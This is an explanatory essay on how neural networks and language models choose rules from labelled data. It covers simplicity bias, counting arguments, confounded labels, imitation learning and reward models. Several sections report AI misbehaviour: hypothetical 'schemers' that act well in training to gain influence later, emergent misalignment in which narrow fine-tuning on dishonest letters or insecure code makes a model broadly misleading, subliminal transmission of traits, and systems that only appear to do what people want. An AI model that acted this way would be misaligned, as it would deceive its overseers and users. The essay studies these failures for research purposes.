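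Shah and colleagues designed their data to bring out the bias, and they only conjecture that their conclusions hold more widely. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a method that counters the bias by getting networks to attend to the vehicle in the same pictures. However, *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites recent work on simplicity bias in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. That work found the bias so strong that researchers could construct datasets on which transformers fail to learn from noisy data.

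### How the amount of data changes the choice

If a learner prefers simple rules and also prefers accurate ones, something has to set the exchange rate between the two. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that networks behave roughly as if they were trying to send someone the labels in the shortest possible message. The message must describe the rule and then correct whatever the rule fails to predict. With N examples, the learner picks the rule p that minimises

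L(p) + N · D(p)

Here L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that the sender needs because the rule predicts less well than the true labelling process. The sender transmits the description only once, but the extra bits add up with every label, so more data favours accurate rules over simple ones.

Suppose the loan files state each applicant's age but give income only as twelve payslips. The income rule then takes longer to describe, say 200 bits compared with 40 for the age rule. If the age rule is wrong on 2% of the files, and the learner attaches 98% confidence to its answers, correcting it takes about 0.14 bits per file. With 1,000 files, the age rule needs about 181 bits in total, which is still less than the income rule's 200. The totals are equal at about 1,130 files, and beyond that the income rule's is smaller.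 If the exceptions made up 10% of the files and the learner's confidence were 90%, the totals would be equal at about 340 files. If there were no exceptions, the age rule's total would stay smaller however many files the bank collected.

Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured handwritten digits. The networks had to classify each digit as smaller or greater than 5, so its shape determined the label, but its colour also predicted the label fairly well. With little data the networks used colour, and with more they moved to shape. In another version, each picture carried a watermark that helped to predict the label but took a lot of memorising. The networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data, but with even more data they began to use the watermarks, which would mislead them on pictures from a new source.

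Across all the versions Marty and colleagues tried, the predicted and actual dataset sizes at which the networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976. This is impressive, but they estimated each feature's description length from how quickly similar networks learned it alone. Their result therefore shows that one can predict which of two competing features a network will favour by measuring how quickly networks learn each one separately. It doesn't independently explain why shape should need a longer description than colour. They also acknowledge that the theory treats the features as cleanly separate, while real networks moved gradually from one to the other.

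Their account is hard to reconcile with the networks that kept relying on a 95% accurate feature when perfect but more complex ones were available. A learner that minimised the length of the message would abandon that feature once it had enough data. Shah and colleagues used enough data for the networks to learn the complex features in isolation, but perhaps not enough for those features to give the shortest message. Or perhaps gradient descent sometimes fails to find the shortest message. Neither paper's experiments show which explanation is right.

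### Training models to differ

Training many learners won't produce different rules if they all have the same bias. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) made pictures from four blocks, which showed a handwritten digit (MNIST), a house number (SVHN), an item of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and a photograph (CIFAR-10). In training, each block predicted the label. In each of four test sets, one block still predicted the label and the other three were randomised. They trained 32 networks from different random starting points, and all 32 used only the digit.

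They then trained 32 networks together with a penalty for being alike. For each training picture, they calculated how a small change to each part of the input representation would alter each network's answer. The penalty grew when two networks were sensitive to the same changes. The networks still had to label the training pictures correctly, and therefore agree on them, but the penalty pushed their answers to differ more on pictures less like the training ones.

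| Accuracy of the best network on each test set | Digits | House numbers | Clothes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this block predicted the label in training | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| Best of 32 ordinary networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Best of 32 networks with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the ordinary networks had learned nothing usable about three of the four blocks. For each of those three, the collection trained with the penalty included networks that used it, although most were less accurate than the same design could be when it had no other block to use.

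This gives the developer a choice of rules but doesn't identify the labeller's, because all of them fit the labels. Teney and colleagues say that choosing among them requires outside information, such as a few examples from the new setting or an expert who knows which part of the picture ought to matter. They make the same point about a set of photographs of activities, where climbers always appear on rock in the training photographs but on ice in the test. The same training photographs and labels could have been used to teach a network to recognise places. On that test, the penalty raised the best network's accuracy only from 64.9% to 67.1%, a much smaller gain than on the artificial pictures.

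Whether a simpler or a more complex rule works better depends on the task. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) adjusted networks' preference for simple rules by learning new activation functions, the small calculations that each unit in a network applies to its input. For image classification, the ordinary bias was close to the best available. A preference for more complex rules helped with tables of data, with predicting quantities, and with some tasks where the simple feature was misleading.

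### Counting the rules that fit

Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard rested partly on the number of possible rules. In *Magical Categories*, he considers black-and-white pictures 256 pixels on a side. Each has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A category either includes or excludes each picture, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible categories. Each label rules out half of the remaining categories, but an enormous number remain after any feasible number of labels. Yudkowsky concludes that supervised learning is almost entirely a matter of inductive bias.

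Some writers on AI risk use the same kind of count to argue that an AI system will probably end up with a bad goal or rule, because only a tiny share of those that fit its training are ones people would want. They call this a counting argument. They have used it in particular to argue that advanced systems will be "schemers", which behave well during training in order to gain influence later.

The argument leads to a false conclusion. For any picture without a label, exactly half of the categories that fit the training labels include it, because each category that includes it has a counterpart that differs only in excluding it. If training were equally likely to produce any of the categories that fit, a network would therefore do no better than chance on new pictures, however many labels it was trained on. Networks often do far better, so training must favour some of these categories over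 others. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* makes this reply by constructing a parallel argument that networks must always overfit, meaning that they fit the training examples and fail on new ones. It attributes the error to the indifference principle, which treats possibilities as equally likely when nobody has a reason to favour one, and which is known to give absurd results.

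Treating all settings of a network as equally likely is very different from treating all rules as equally likely, because some rules are produced by many more settings than others. Suppose a tiny network receives two facts about an applicant, each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether she earns over £30,000 and whether she is over forty. It multiplies each fact by a weight, adds a third number, and approves her if the total is above zero. There are four kinds of applicant, and a rule can approve or reject each kind, so there are 16 possible rules. If the two weights and the third number can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings. Only 2 of the 16 rules give every applicant the same answer, but 16 of the 27 settings produce one of those two rules. No setting produces the rule "approve anyone who meets exactly one of the two tests".

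Larger networks also favour simple functions. *Neural Redshift* (2024) found this bias in networks with random weights, before any training, so it does not come only from the training algorithm.

Alex Turner's essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* grew out of a draft of the reply about overfitting and applies the criticism to counting arguments for deceptive systems. Turner says he is removing a bad argument for pessimism and has not shown that making AI systems safe is easy. That scope seems right to me.

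In Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir, argue about how far the criticism goes. Simplicia's main example is addition on a clock face, where 10 plus 4 is 2. A small network trained on some of the sums gets the others right, even though the rules that fit the training sums but fail on the rest vastly outnumber those that get every sum right. Doomimir answers that this problem has one consistent solution and that messier tasks do not. Simplicia replies that the results on messy tasks are also encouraging. She cites two systems that represent English words as lists of numbers, built with different code and trained on different text. Their lists look completely different, but when each word is described by its similarity to a shared set of reference words, the two systems' descriptions are extremely similar.

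An agent trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level goes right and ignores the coin when it has been moved. It is easy to explain afterwards that training never separated the goal of going right from the goal of collecting the coin. In his better reply, Doomimir asks whether anyone would have predicted this failure, and claims that anyone who really understood how existing language models work inside would see thousands like it.

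Simplicia's sums and Turner's criticism show that we can infer very little about the chance of learning a bad rule from the number of bad rules, but they do not show that the favoured rule is the labeller's. The evidence from held-back sums, and from tests on ordinary text and images, mostly concerns inputs like the training ones, on which the loan office's age rule would also do well. The pessimists' cases mostly concern inputs unlike anything in training, and for those inputs they have mainly offered arguments about what powerful systems would do. The tests with pictures of digits and vehicles come closest to covering both kinds of input, because the networks generalised perfectly to new pictures of the same kind and failed once the digit no longer matched the label. Both results occurred because the networks favoured some of the rules that fit the labels over others.

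I would therefore keep Yudkowsky's original conclusion and drop the alarming one that others have drawn from counting the rules that fit the labels. Inductive bias mostly determines which of those rules a learner chooses, so someone has to examine the bias to find out whether it favors the rule we want.

### When the learner has already read a great deal

Everything so far concerns networks that start with random weights. A pretrained model starts with concepts it has already learned, and these change which rules are easy for it to describe. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining already supplies part of the description of complex rules, so a learner can reach them with fewer labelled examples. For a model that has read thousands of pages about lending, "can afford the repayments" may be easier to describe than a cut-off on the applicant's age.

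Such a model may also have concepts of the people who produce labels. Working out who is writing helps it predict the next word of a document, because an accountant and a novelist continue the same sentence differently. Fine-tuning draws on the same concepts, so if the new examples all look like the work of a certain sort of person, the model can fit them by writing as that sort of person would.

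Suppose the bank fine-tunes a language model on the officer's letters to applicants, and every letter understates what the loan will cost. Suppose honest writers understate the cost in 2% of such letters and dishonest writers in 80%. An understated cost is then 40 times as likely if the writer is dishonest, and understated costs in three independent letters are 64,000 times as likely. If the model learns to imitate a dishonest writer, it may also give misleading answers about medicine or car repairs, although the letters mention neither.

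The narrower rule "understate the cost in loan letters and be honest everywhere else" would fit the letters just as well. But it needs an exception that the broad rule doesn't, and the broad rule may be simpler for a model that already has the concept of a dishonest person. The calculation is only an analogy for training, which adjusts the model's parameters to lower its average error and isn't guaranteed to give the same result as a careful weighing of hypotheses.

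Treutlein and colleagues (2024) studied whether language models can infer a hidden fact from scattered training examples that each reveal little of it. Betley and colleagues (2025) studied models that misbehaved broadly after being fine-tuned on insecure code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Later work uses the term "weird generalization" for cases like this, where narrow training has surprising, broad effects.

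The same reasoning suggests a remedy that leaves the labels unchanged. Before each of the officer's letters, a developer can add an instruction that asks for a misleading letter to use in a staff training exercise. Honest and dishonest writers would now produce much the same text. If each would do so 90% of the time, even a thousand such letters would not be evidence that the writer is dishonest. When the bank later uses the model without the instruction, there is less reason to expect misleading letters, let alone bad advice about car repairs. This is the idea behind inoculation prompting, in which a developer changes what the model learns from the labels by giving a context for them during training.

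A pretrained model can pick up something about the labeller that no single label expresses, which a network trained from scratch could hardly do. But it can also pick up something false. Perhaps the officer is honest and the bank's template had the wrong interest rate in it. The letters would be identical to those a dishonest officer would send, and the model would be imitating dishonesty that wasn't there.

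### Selecting a concept the model already has

In *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth considers the hopeful possibility that a few imperfect labels could be enough to select human values from among the concepts a model has already learned by predicting unlabelled data.

Good prediction does not guarantee that a model has a usable concept of the thing one cares about. A perfect molecule-by-molecule simulation of some people would predict everything they do, so in one sense it would contain everything there is to know about their values. But nobody could point to the part of the simulation that is their values, just as nobody could point to "tree" in a list of the positions of a forest's molecules.

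Real networks nevertheless seem to have such concepts. Wentworth notes that networks trained only to predict often contain a single unit, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees. He attributes this to "tree" being a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to things far away and drops the rest. For example, the exact position of a molecule in the bark makes no practical difference to anything across the valley. A network that can't track every molecule has to use summaries like this. Wentworth thinks networks may represent human values in the same way, and gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of them.

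Labels would then only need to pick out a ready-made concept, not define it from nothing. They could be quite noisy, provided that the concept fitted them better than the alternatives did. Transfer learning gives this some support, since developers routinely succeed in adapting a pretrained model to new categories with relatively few examples. But they usually measure that success on ordinary examples, where the intended concept and similar but wrong concepts give the same labels, so the support is limited.

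The labelling process itself is a rival rule that should worry anyone who hopes for this outcome. If the officer reverses one decision in ten on Friday afternoons, "can afford the repayments" predicts her labels well, but "what this officer will write, given the time of the week" predicts them better. A learner that had enough data and could see the time on each file would do best by modelling the officer, including her tiredness. Wentworth says the data must be good enough for the concept of human values to be useful to the learner, but poor enough that the learner never learns how people actually produced the data. He allows that it may be impossible to meet both conditions.

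His window resembles the middle range in the watermark experiment, where networks had enough data to switch from colour to shape but not enough to switch from shape to the watermarks. Nobody has shown that the resemblance holds for values, but if it does, collecting more labels could move a developer past the window as well as into it.

Assuming that a simple representation of human values exists, Wentworth gives a 10–20% chance that training on labels would lead a system to use it. He gives the whole path about a 10% chance of working in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He offers these figures as guesses. He thinks the most likely failure is a system that only appears to do what people want, because people keep the systems that look right to them.

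### Traits carried by unrelated data

Unlike the routes described so far, subliminal learning appears not to need a recognisable connection between the labels and what the learner picks up. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told a language model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They fine-tuned other models, the students, on the numbers. The numbers contained no mention of cats, but some students came to name the cat as their favourite animal and to answer with cat puns.

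Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and showed it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) showed it in another small open model, Gemma-3-4B-it.

A theorem about a single small step of training helps explain how this is possible. It requires the teacher and the student to start from the same model. As a toy case, suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, a and b, both starting at 0. Its liking for cats is a + b, and the number it writes down is a. Training the teacher to like cats raises both a and b to 0.1, so its liking for cats becomes 0.2 and it writes 0.1. A student that starts from the same model and is trained only to write 0.1 must raise its own a to 0.1. Its liking for cats therefore rises to 0.1, half as much as the teacher's, although its training data contained nothing about cats.

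A student from a different model also writes down a, but its liking for cats is b − a. Learning to write 0.1 therefore gives this student a slight dislike of cats. The teacher's outputs pass on the trait only to a student whose adjustable numbers do the same jobs as the teacher's.

The general argument is short. Let θ be the list of adjustable numbers in the shared starting model, and let the teacher's training change it by a small amount Δ. For a given input, let J be the table that says how much each output changes when each adjustable number changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, it moves by

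η · JᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step, and Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply its change by Δ entry by entry and add up the results. This gives

η · |JΔ|²

which is a sum of squares and so cannot be negative. On any input whatsoever, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. If the teacher's change came from a gradient step to lower some error, such as the error of failing to praise cats, then the student's step also lowers that error or leaves it the same, as long as the steps are small enough to ignore curvature.

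If the student starts from a different model than the teacher, it has a different table in place of J, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to cats. J and the student's table no longer combine into a square, so training could move the student away from the trait as easily as toward it.

The argument covers only one small training step by a student trained on the teacher's exact outputs, whereas the students in the experiments were trained on finished text over many steps. It also doesn't establish the size of the effect, which could be too small to notice. In the cat experiment, the teacher got its trait from an instruction, with no change to its parameters, so the argument applies there only if the instruction affected the outputs much as a small change to the parameters would have.

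The 2026 paper's title raises a further challenge by calling subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure. If the challenge is right for open models, the effect depends on how a developer updates the student as well as on where the student starts, so it may not occur with every kind of training.

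The theorem requires the labeller and the learner to share a starting model, which suggests that it does not extend to human labellers, though the experiments did not test this. A loan officer's brain and the bank's program did not start as copies of one model and have no adjustable numbers in common, so nothing makes a small change in her correspond to a small change in the program. If she became obsessed with cats, the theorem would give no reason to expect her loan decisions to pass this on. Her traits would have to reach the program in the ordinary way, by affecting her answers in a manner that the learner can recognise or that correlates with something else in the files.

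Labels from an AI judge differ from the officer's because the judge and the learner may be descended from the same pretrained model. If a developer replaces the officer with such a judge, the new labels could transmit unrelated traits to the learner in a way the officer's labels did not, even if the decisions are identical on every file that anyone checks.

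## Information the labeller used and the learner lacks

In the example so far, the officer and the program have had the same file. In practice, people often label using information that nobody records. A doctor deciding from a scan whether to refer a patient for a biopsy may also have examined the patient, while the program that learns from her decisions is given only the scan.

Her label is again Y = f(X, U), where X is now the scan and U is what she felt during the examination. The favourable case required U to be independent of X, but here they are dependent because a lump she can feel often also shows up on the scan.

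Suppose a doctor examines 1,000 patients and feels a lump in 500 of them. A shadow appears on the scans of 400 patients with a lump and 100 without one. The doctor refers everyone with a lump and half of the patients who have a shadow but no lump. The hospital stores the scans and her decisions, but not whether she felt a lump.

In these records, the doctor refers 450 of the 500 patients with a shadow and 100 of the 500 without one. If an auditor secretly swaps the scans so that every patient appears to have a shadow, and the doctor examines the patients as usual, she refers the 500 with a lump and half of the rest, or 750 in all. If the auditor makes every scan clear instead, the doctor refers only the 500 with a lump.

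| Scan | Share referred in the records | Share referred if an auditor supplies the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 90% | 75% |
| Clear | 20% | 50% |

A program trained on the records learns the middle column, in which a shadow goes with a 70-point rise in referrals. The effect of a shadow on the doctor is 25 points. In general,

P(y | x) = Σᵤ P(u | x) · P(y | x, u)

P(y | do(x)) = Σᵤ P(u) · P(y | x, u)

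Both formulas average the doctor's answers over what she might have felt. In the records, lumps are more common among patients with a shadow, so the first average gives more weight to patients with lumps. A shadow that the auditor supplied is no evidence about the patient, so the second average uses the overall share of patients with lumps. Ortega (2024), in *How to translate third-person into first-person?*, expresses the difference as a ratio, P(x, u) / (P(x) · P(u)). Multiplying each term of the second sum by this ratio gives the matching term of the first. The ratio is 1.6 for a shadow with a lump and 0.4 for a shadow without one. If X and U were independent, it would always be 1.

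The lump is a confounder, an unrecorded factor that influences both the input and the label. More scans would not correct for it. Even the best possible program would disagree with the doctor about 15% of the patients, namely the 100 with a lump and a clear scan and the 50 she sent home despite a shadow. On similar patients, the program would still predict the correct referral rates. But if the hospital bought a scanner that put false shadows on the scans of healthy people, the program would give each of them a 90% chance of referral, while the doctor would refer half.

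### When copying still works

The hospital could start recording what the doctor feels. Recording the missing information is harder when nobody knows what the labeller noticed, as with a driver filmed by a camera above the road. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) ask when a learner can match a demonstrator's performance without having all of her information. They assume that nobody records how well she did, so the learner can't search for the actions with the best results.

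In their main example, a drone films a motorway from above. The footage shows the positions and speeds of the cars, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver watches. In a simplified version, the traffic and the tail light each take one of two values, and the light is equally likely to take either value whatever the traffic does. The right action is, say, to accelerate if the two values match and to hold back if they don't. The driver sees both, always acts correctly, and scores 1. On film she accelerates half of the time in either kind of traffic. A learner that copies these frequencies exactly chooses between the two actions at random, with equal probability, and scores 0.5.

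To find out when this happens, Zhang and colleagues draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. If the learner sees everything the demonstrator bases her action on, and no hidden factor connects her action to anything else in the diagram, copying her is safe. This is the usual justification for behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning on recorded demonstrations.

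Zhang and colleagues also give a weaker condition, the *π-backdoor criterion*. It uses the diagram with the arrows out of the action removed, so any remaining connection between the action and the outcome comes from something other than the action's effect. The criterion is met if some set of inputs available to the learner makes the action and the outcome independent in this altered diagram once the values of those inputs are fixed. The learner can then match the demonstrator's results by copying how often she takes each action given those inputs. They prove that if no such set exists, the diagram alone cannot guarantee success.

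The tail light fails this test because it affects both the driver's action and whether that action is good. If it affected only her action, copying would work, because she would be reacting to something irrelevant. The learner could replace her reactions with random ones of the same frequency without doing worse.

The criterion also implies that giving the learner more inputs can make it worse. In another version of the motorway example, the film shows whether a car in the left lane brakes. That car's braking depends on both the tail light and the weather, which nobody records and which also affects the outcome. The driver's choices don't depend on the weather, but a learner that uses the other car's braking to predict them acts differently in different weather. In a simulated test, the learner without this input almost exactly reproduced the driver's distribution of outcomes, with a distance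 of 0.0018. With the input, the distance was 0.29.

Even where the criterion fails, the learner can sometimes use the recorded frequencies to match the labeller's results. Suppose a driver's safety depends only on the gap she leaves to the car ahead, and that the film shows the gap. To be as safe as she was, the learner needs only to produce the same distribution of gaps. If braking leaves a safe gap 90% of the time and coasting does so 50% of the time, and the driver had a safe gap in 80% of the recordings, the learner should brake 75% of the time. It will then be as safe as she was on average, though it may brake on different occasions and has not learned how she decided when to brake.

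All of this relies on having the right causal diagram, which generally cannot be inferred from the recordings. Zhang and colleagues ran their tests on synthetic data in which they knew the causes.

### An imitator that learns from its own actions

A different problem arises when a learner's earlier actions become part of its input. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from recordings that show which box she opened and what was in it, but not what she knew.

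The model works perfectly as a predictor. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half. When she opens box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right, because she would not have opened box 1 otherwise.

Now let the model choose. It again gives each box one half, so it picks at random, and suppose it picks box 1. If it goes on predicting as before, it calculates the probability that the prize is in box 1 given that somebody opened box 1:

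P(prize in 1 | opened 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model now predicts a prize with certainty, although its choice of box was equivalent to a coin toss. It would have predicted a prize with the same certainty if it had chosen box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

The calculation is correct for the expert's actions, because the location of the prize caused them. It did not cause the model's action, so the model should treat that action as an intervention:

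P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = P(prize in 1) = ½

Ortega and colleagues distinguish this from confounding in the recordings. The model has learned exactly how the expert's actions correlate with their results, and it errs only when it applies this to actions she did not take.

One might expect the frog to put things right. But the model has ruled out a frog in the box it opened, so if it finds one, the same calculation comes to 0 divided by 0 and gives no answer. When the expert sometimes makes mistakes and the results are partly random, the calculation does give an answer, but it can still mislead the model. In another of their examples, a player chooses repeatedly among five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which is best, though she pulls it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Write θ for the best lever,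 a for the lever pulled and o for the result. The two ways of updating are

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means that one must divide by the total to get probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose an imitator that starts with no idea which lever is best pulls lever 3 and wins nothing.

| | Conditioning on the pull | Treating the pull as an intervention |
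|---|---|---|
| Weight for lever 3 | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03 | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 |
| Weight for each other lever | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015 | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 |
| Probability that lever 3 is best | 0.03 / 0.09 = 33% | 0.05 / 0.65 = 8% |

After losing on lever 3, the imitator that conditions on its own pull has raised its probability that lever 3 is best from 20% to 33%. The pull counts 6 to 1 in favour of lever 3 over any other lever, because the expert would be six times as likely to pull lever 3 if it were best than if another lever were. The loss counts only 3 to 1 against it, so each further loss on lever 3 doubles its odds against every other lever. After ten losses in a row, the imitator would assign it a probability above 99%.

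Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each method. The imitator that conditioned on its own pulls settled on a wrong lever in two of its three runs. In one of these, it pulled that lever nineteen times and won five times. The imitator that treated its pulls as interventions tried more levers at first and mostly pulled the best one by the end of all three runs. Six runs are weak evidence on their own, but the arithmetic explains the results.

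Ortega and colleagues apply the argument to language models, whose actions are the words they write. A model trained on human text has learned that people who write a confident answer usually had some reason for it. Once the model has written a confident answer itself, the same pattern makes it more likely to continue as if there had been a reason. To avoid this, it would have to leave out the factor P(a | θ) for the words it wrote and keep it for the words its user wrote. Ortega and colleagues give the example of an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after a customer has told it twice that the menu is tacos. They do not measure how often real models do this, and they expect the effect to be small when the conversation reveals most of the information the model needs.

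Their remedy is *counterfactual teaching*. During training, the learner chooses an action and experiences its consequences, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what she would have done. The error depends on the probability the learner had given to the expert's action. The learner thus sees histories that contain its own uninformed choices, each followed by the expert's answer, and it learns how little evidence those choices provide about the hidden fact.

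This needs an expert who is present during training. If the learner pulls lever 2 where the recorded expert pulled lever 4, the rest of the recording no longer applies. The trainer cannot switch to another recording that begins with lever 2, because a different lever may have been best that day. Having recordings of every possible sequence would not solve this problem. Ortega and colleagues left imitation from recordings alone as an open problem, and in his 2024 note Ortega still calls it a grand challenge. He suggests that the learner would have to propose its own explanation for the demonstrator's actions.

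### Training through interaction

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) examines how much it matters whether the learner acts during training. It considers hidden facts that stay the same throughout a task, such as which lever is best. A learner can eventually work out such a fact because it keeps affecting what happens, whereas the driver's tail light may change from moment to moment and leave no trace in the film.

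In the five-lever task, they varied how often the expert made mistakes and how often the feedback was wrong. They compared imitators that updated in the two ways set out above, in 100 trials of 2,000 steps per setting. The imitator that treated its pulls as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback contained any information. The other imitator matched her in some settings and failed in others, with a sharp boundary between them. Where it failed, it picked a lever at random and repeated it, so it was right one time in five. Engineers had reported similar behaviour, known as latching, in driving systems that kept repeating their last steering or braking command.

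The imitator counts each pull as 6 to 1 evidence for a lever and each loss as 3 to 1 evidence against it, so evidence for a wrong lever accumulates even when it loses. If the best lever paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, a loss would count 19 to 1 against, and the imitator would usually abandon a wrong lever. The boundary may be sharp because a small change in the feedback can determine whether evidence for a wrong lever grows or shrinks, and over 2,000 steps even a slight imbalance decides the outcome. Swamy and colleagues also found that cloning worked in more settings when the expert made more errors. Her choices then reveal less about the best lever, so an imitator that mistakes its own choices for hers is less misled.

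They proved that learners trained through interaction can match the expert's long-run average performance if the history eventually reveals what matters about the hidden fact and the learner can recover from early mistakes. For learners trained only on recordings, their guarantee includes the sum of all the early errors, and for some problems no better guarantee is possible.

They then trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that the expert could see and the learner could not. In one task the learner knew only whether it was running too fast or too slowly, and in the other it found out the target after 200 steps. Cloning from recordings got worse when the learner was also given its last five steps, although this history should have helped it infer the target. DAgger, a method in which the expert labels the situations that the learner gets itself into, showed no such sharp decline,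 and with enough training the history made its predictions of the expert's actions more accurate. These results come from only four runs per method, and the expert was another program, which could supply as many labels as the researchers wanted. A human expert would have to watch the learner and keep saying what she would have done.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents a more recent method for learning from recordings. It separates the hidden factors that the expert sees from noise that neither the expert nor the learner sees, such as a crosswind that disturbs both the car's position and the steering. The method uses earlier parts of each recording as *instruments*, quantities that help to predict the current inputs but are unrelated to the current noise. It outperformed earlier causal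 methods on simulated control tasks. It relies on added assumptions about the hidden factors, which Ortega and colleagues had said any solution from recordings would need.

### Users who judge the answers to their own questions

Comparisons between a chatbot's replies have a confounder whenever the person who judges the replies also wrote the prompt. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, doctors ask about obscure medical topics and prefer replies full of jargon. A reward model trained without information about who is asking may learn that people like jargon in replies about obscure diseases. It will then give a high score to a jargon-filled reply to a frightened patient who has just received the diagnosis. The doctors' labels were accurate, but their profession influenced both the prompts they wrote and the replies they chose.

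A related weakness appears even without a confounder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took replies that already had scores for truthfulness and for following instructions, and chose the better of two replies with a formula that put a quarter of the weight on truthfulness and the rest on following instructions. They trained reward models on the texts and the choices but not the scores. A model trained on data where the two qualities had a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset, chose correctly in 67.8% of new pairs of the same kind, but in 59.7% of pairs where one reply was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. A model trained on data with no correlation chose correctly in 64.5% of these conflicting pairs.

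Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's main case study uses HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons in two parts. In one part, people asked for assistance and chose the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, and the labels mark the more harmless reply as the better one. Nobody in the original data judged a provocation for helpfulness or an ordinary request for harmlessness. Other researchers had since added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often the type of prompt matched the labeller's aim. They made training sets of 30,000 comparisons with match rates from 50%, where the type of prompt is no help in predicting the aim, to 100%, as in the original data.

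They trained three kinds of reward model, all of which received the labeller's aim as an input. The base model added the aim to its other inputs. The multihead model computed a shared summary of the text without using the aim, then scored that summary with a separate component for each aim. The adversarial model also had a component trained to predict the aim from the summary, while training altered the summary to make the prediction harder. This was meant to remove information about the type of prompt and keep whatever made a reply helpful or harmless.

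| Share of training examples where prompt type and aim match | Matched test pairs: base | Matched: multihead | Matched: adversarial | Mismatched test pairs: base | Mismatched: multihead | Mismatched: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
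| 100% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When the prompt type and the aim always matched in training, all three models scored only slightly above chance (50%) on mismatched pairs, and the adversarial model scored lowest. A better design can help a model learn more from a few mismatched examples, but it can't compensate for having none. Mismatching just a tenth of the training examples raised the adversarial model's score on mismatched pairs by 5.4 points, more than half the gain from complete randomisation, without lowering its score on matched pairs.

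Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge an important simplification in their study, which gave the models each labeller's aim. The difficulty therefore came from missing combinations of aim and prompt. A company that collects clicks from its users doesn't usually know their aims, so its reward model may fail to separate the effects of the aim and the text even when every combination occurs. The study's labels were also synthetic, and so only a stand-in for what people would have chosen.

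Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue from these results that developers should change how they collect preferences. Ideally, a developer would assign prompts and replies at random to a representative group of people. The developer could also generate pairs of replies that differ in only one respect, such as length, and focus on the comparisons where the reward model is least certain. To learn about people's aims, it could ask them for their reasons or use what it knows about their background and earlier conversations.

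The case for deliberately creating the missing combinations is strong, and it agrees with what Sen and colleagues found when they had a labeller judge altered files. But random assignment can send a doctor's question about drug interactions to a layperson who may have little idea which answer is better, and no use for either. Her choice would be free of confounding but would provide little evidence of what doctors need. Randomising also doesn't remove real disagreement. If doctors like jargon and patients don't, a single reward model will average their preferences, however the developer assigned the prompts.

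### Blindfolding the demonstrator

A trainer can give the labeller less information instead of giving the learner more. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, tried this with video games and a robot arm. They hid part of the scene from the human demonstrators but recorded all of it for the learner. The learner therefore had at least as much visual information as the demonstrators, whether or not part of the scene was hidden from them.

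One game was a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. Ordinary demonstrators saw the whole maze and took a short route. Blindfolded demonstrators saw only the area around the mouse and had to explore, so their demonstrations averaged 52 steps instead of about 29. Zisselman and colleagues collected 20 demonstrations of each type on each of 200 mazes and trained the same kind of network on each set. Both networks came close to the maximum score on the training mazes. On new mazes, the network trained on blindfolded demonstrations kept improving with more training, while the other's score fell slightly. The same happened in a harder game with keys and locks.

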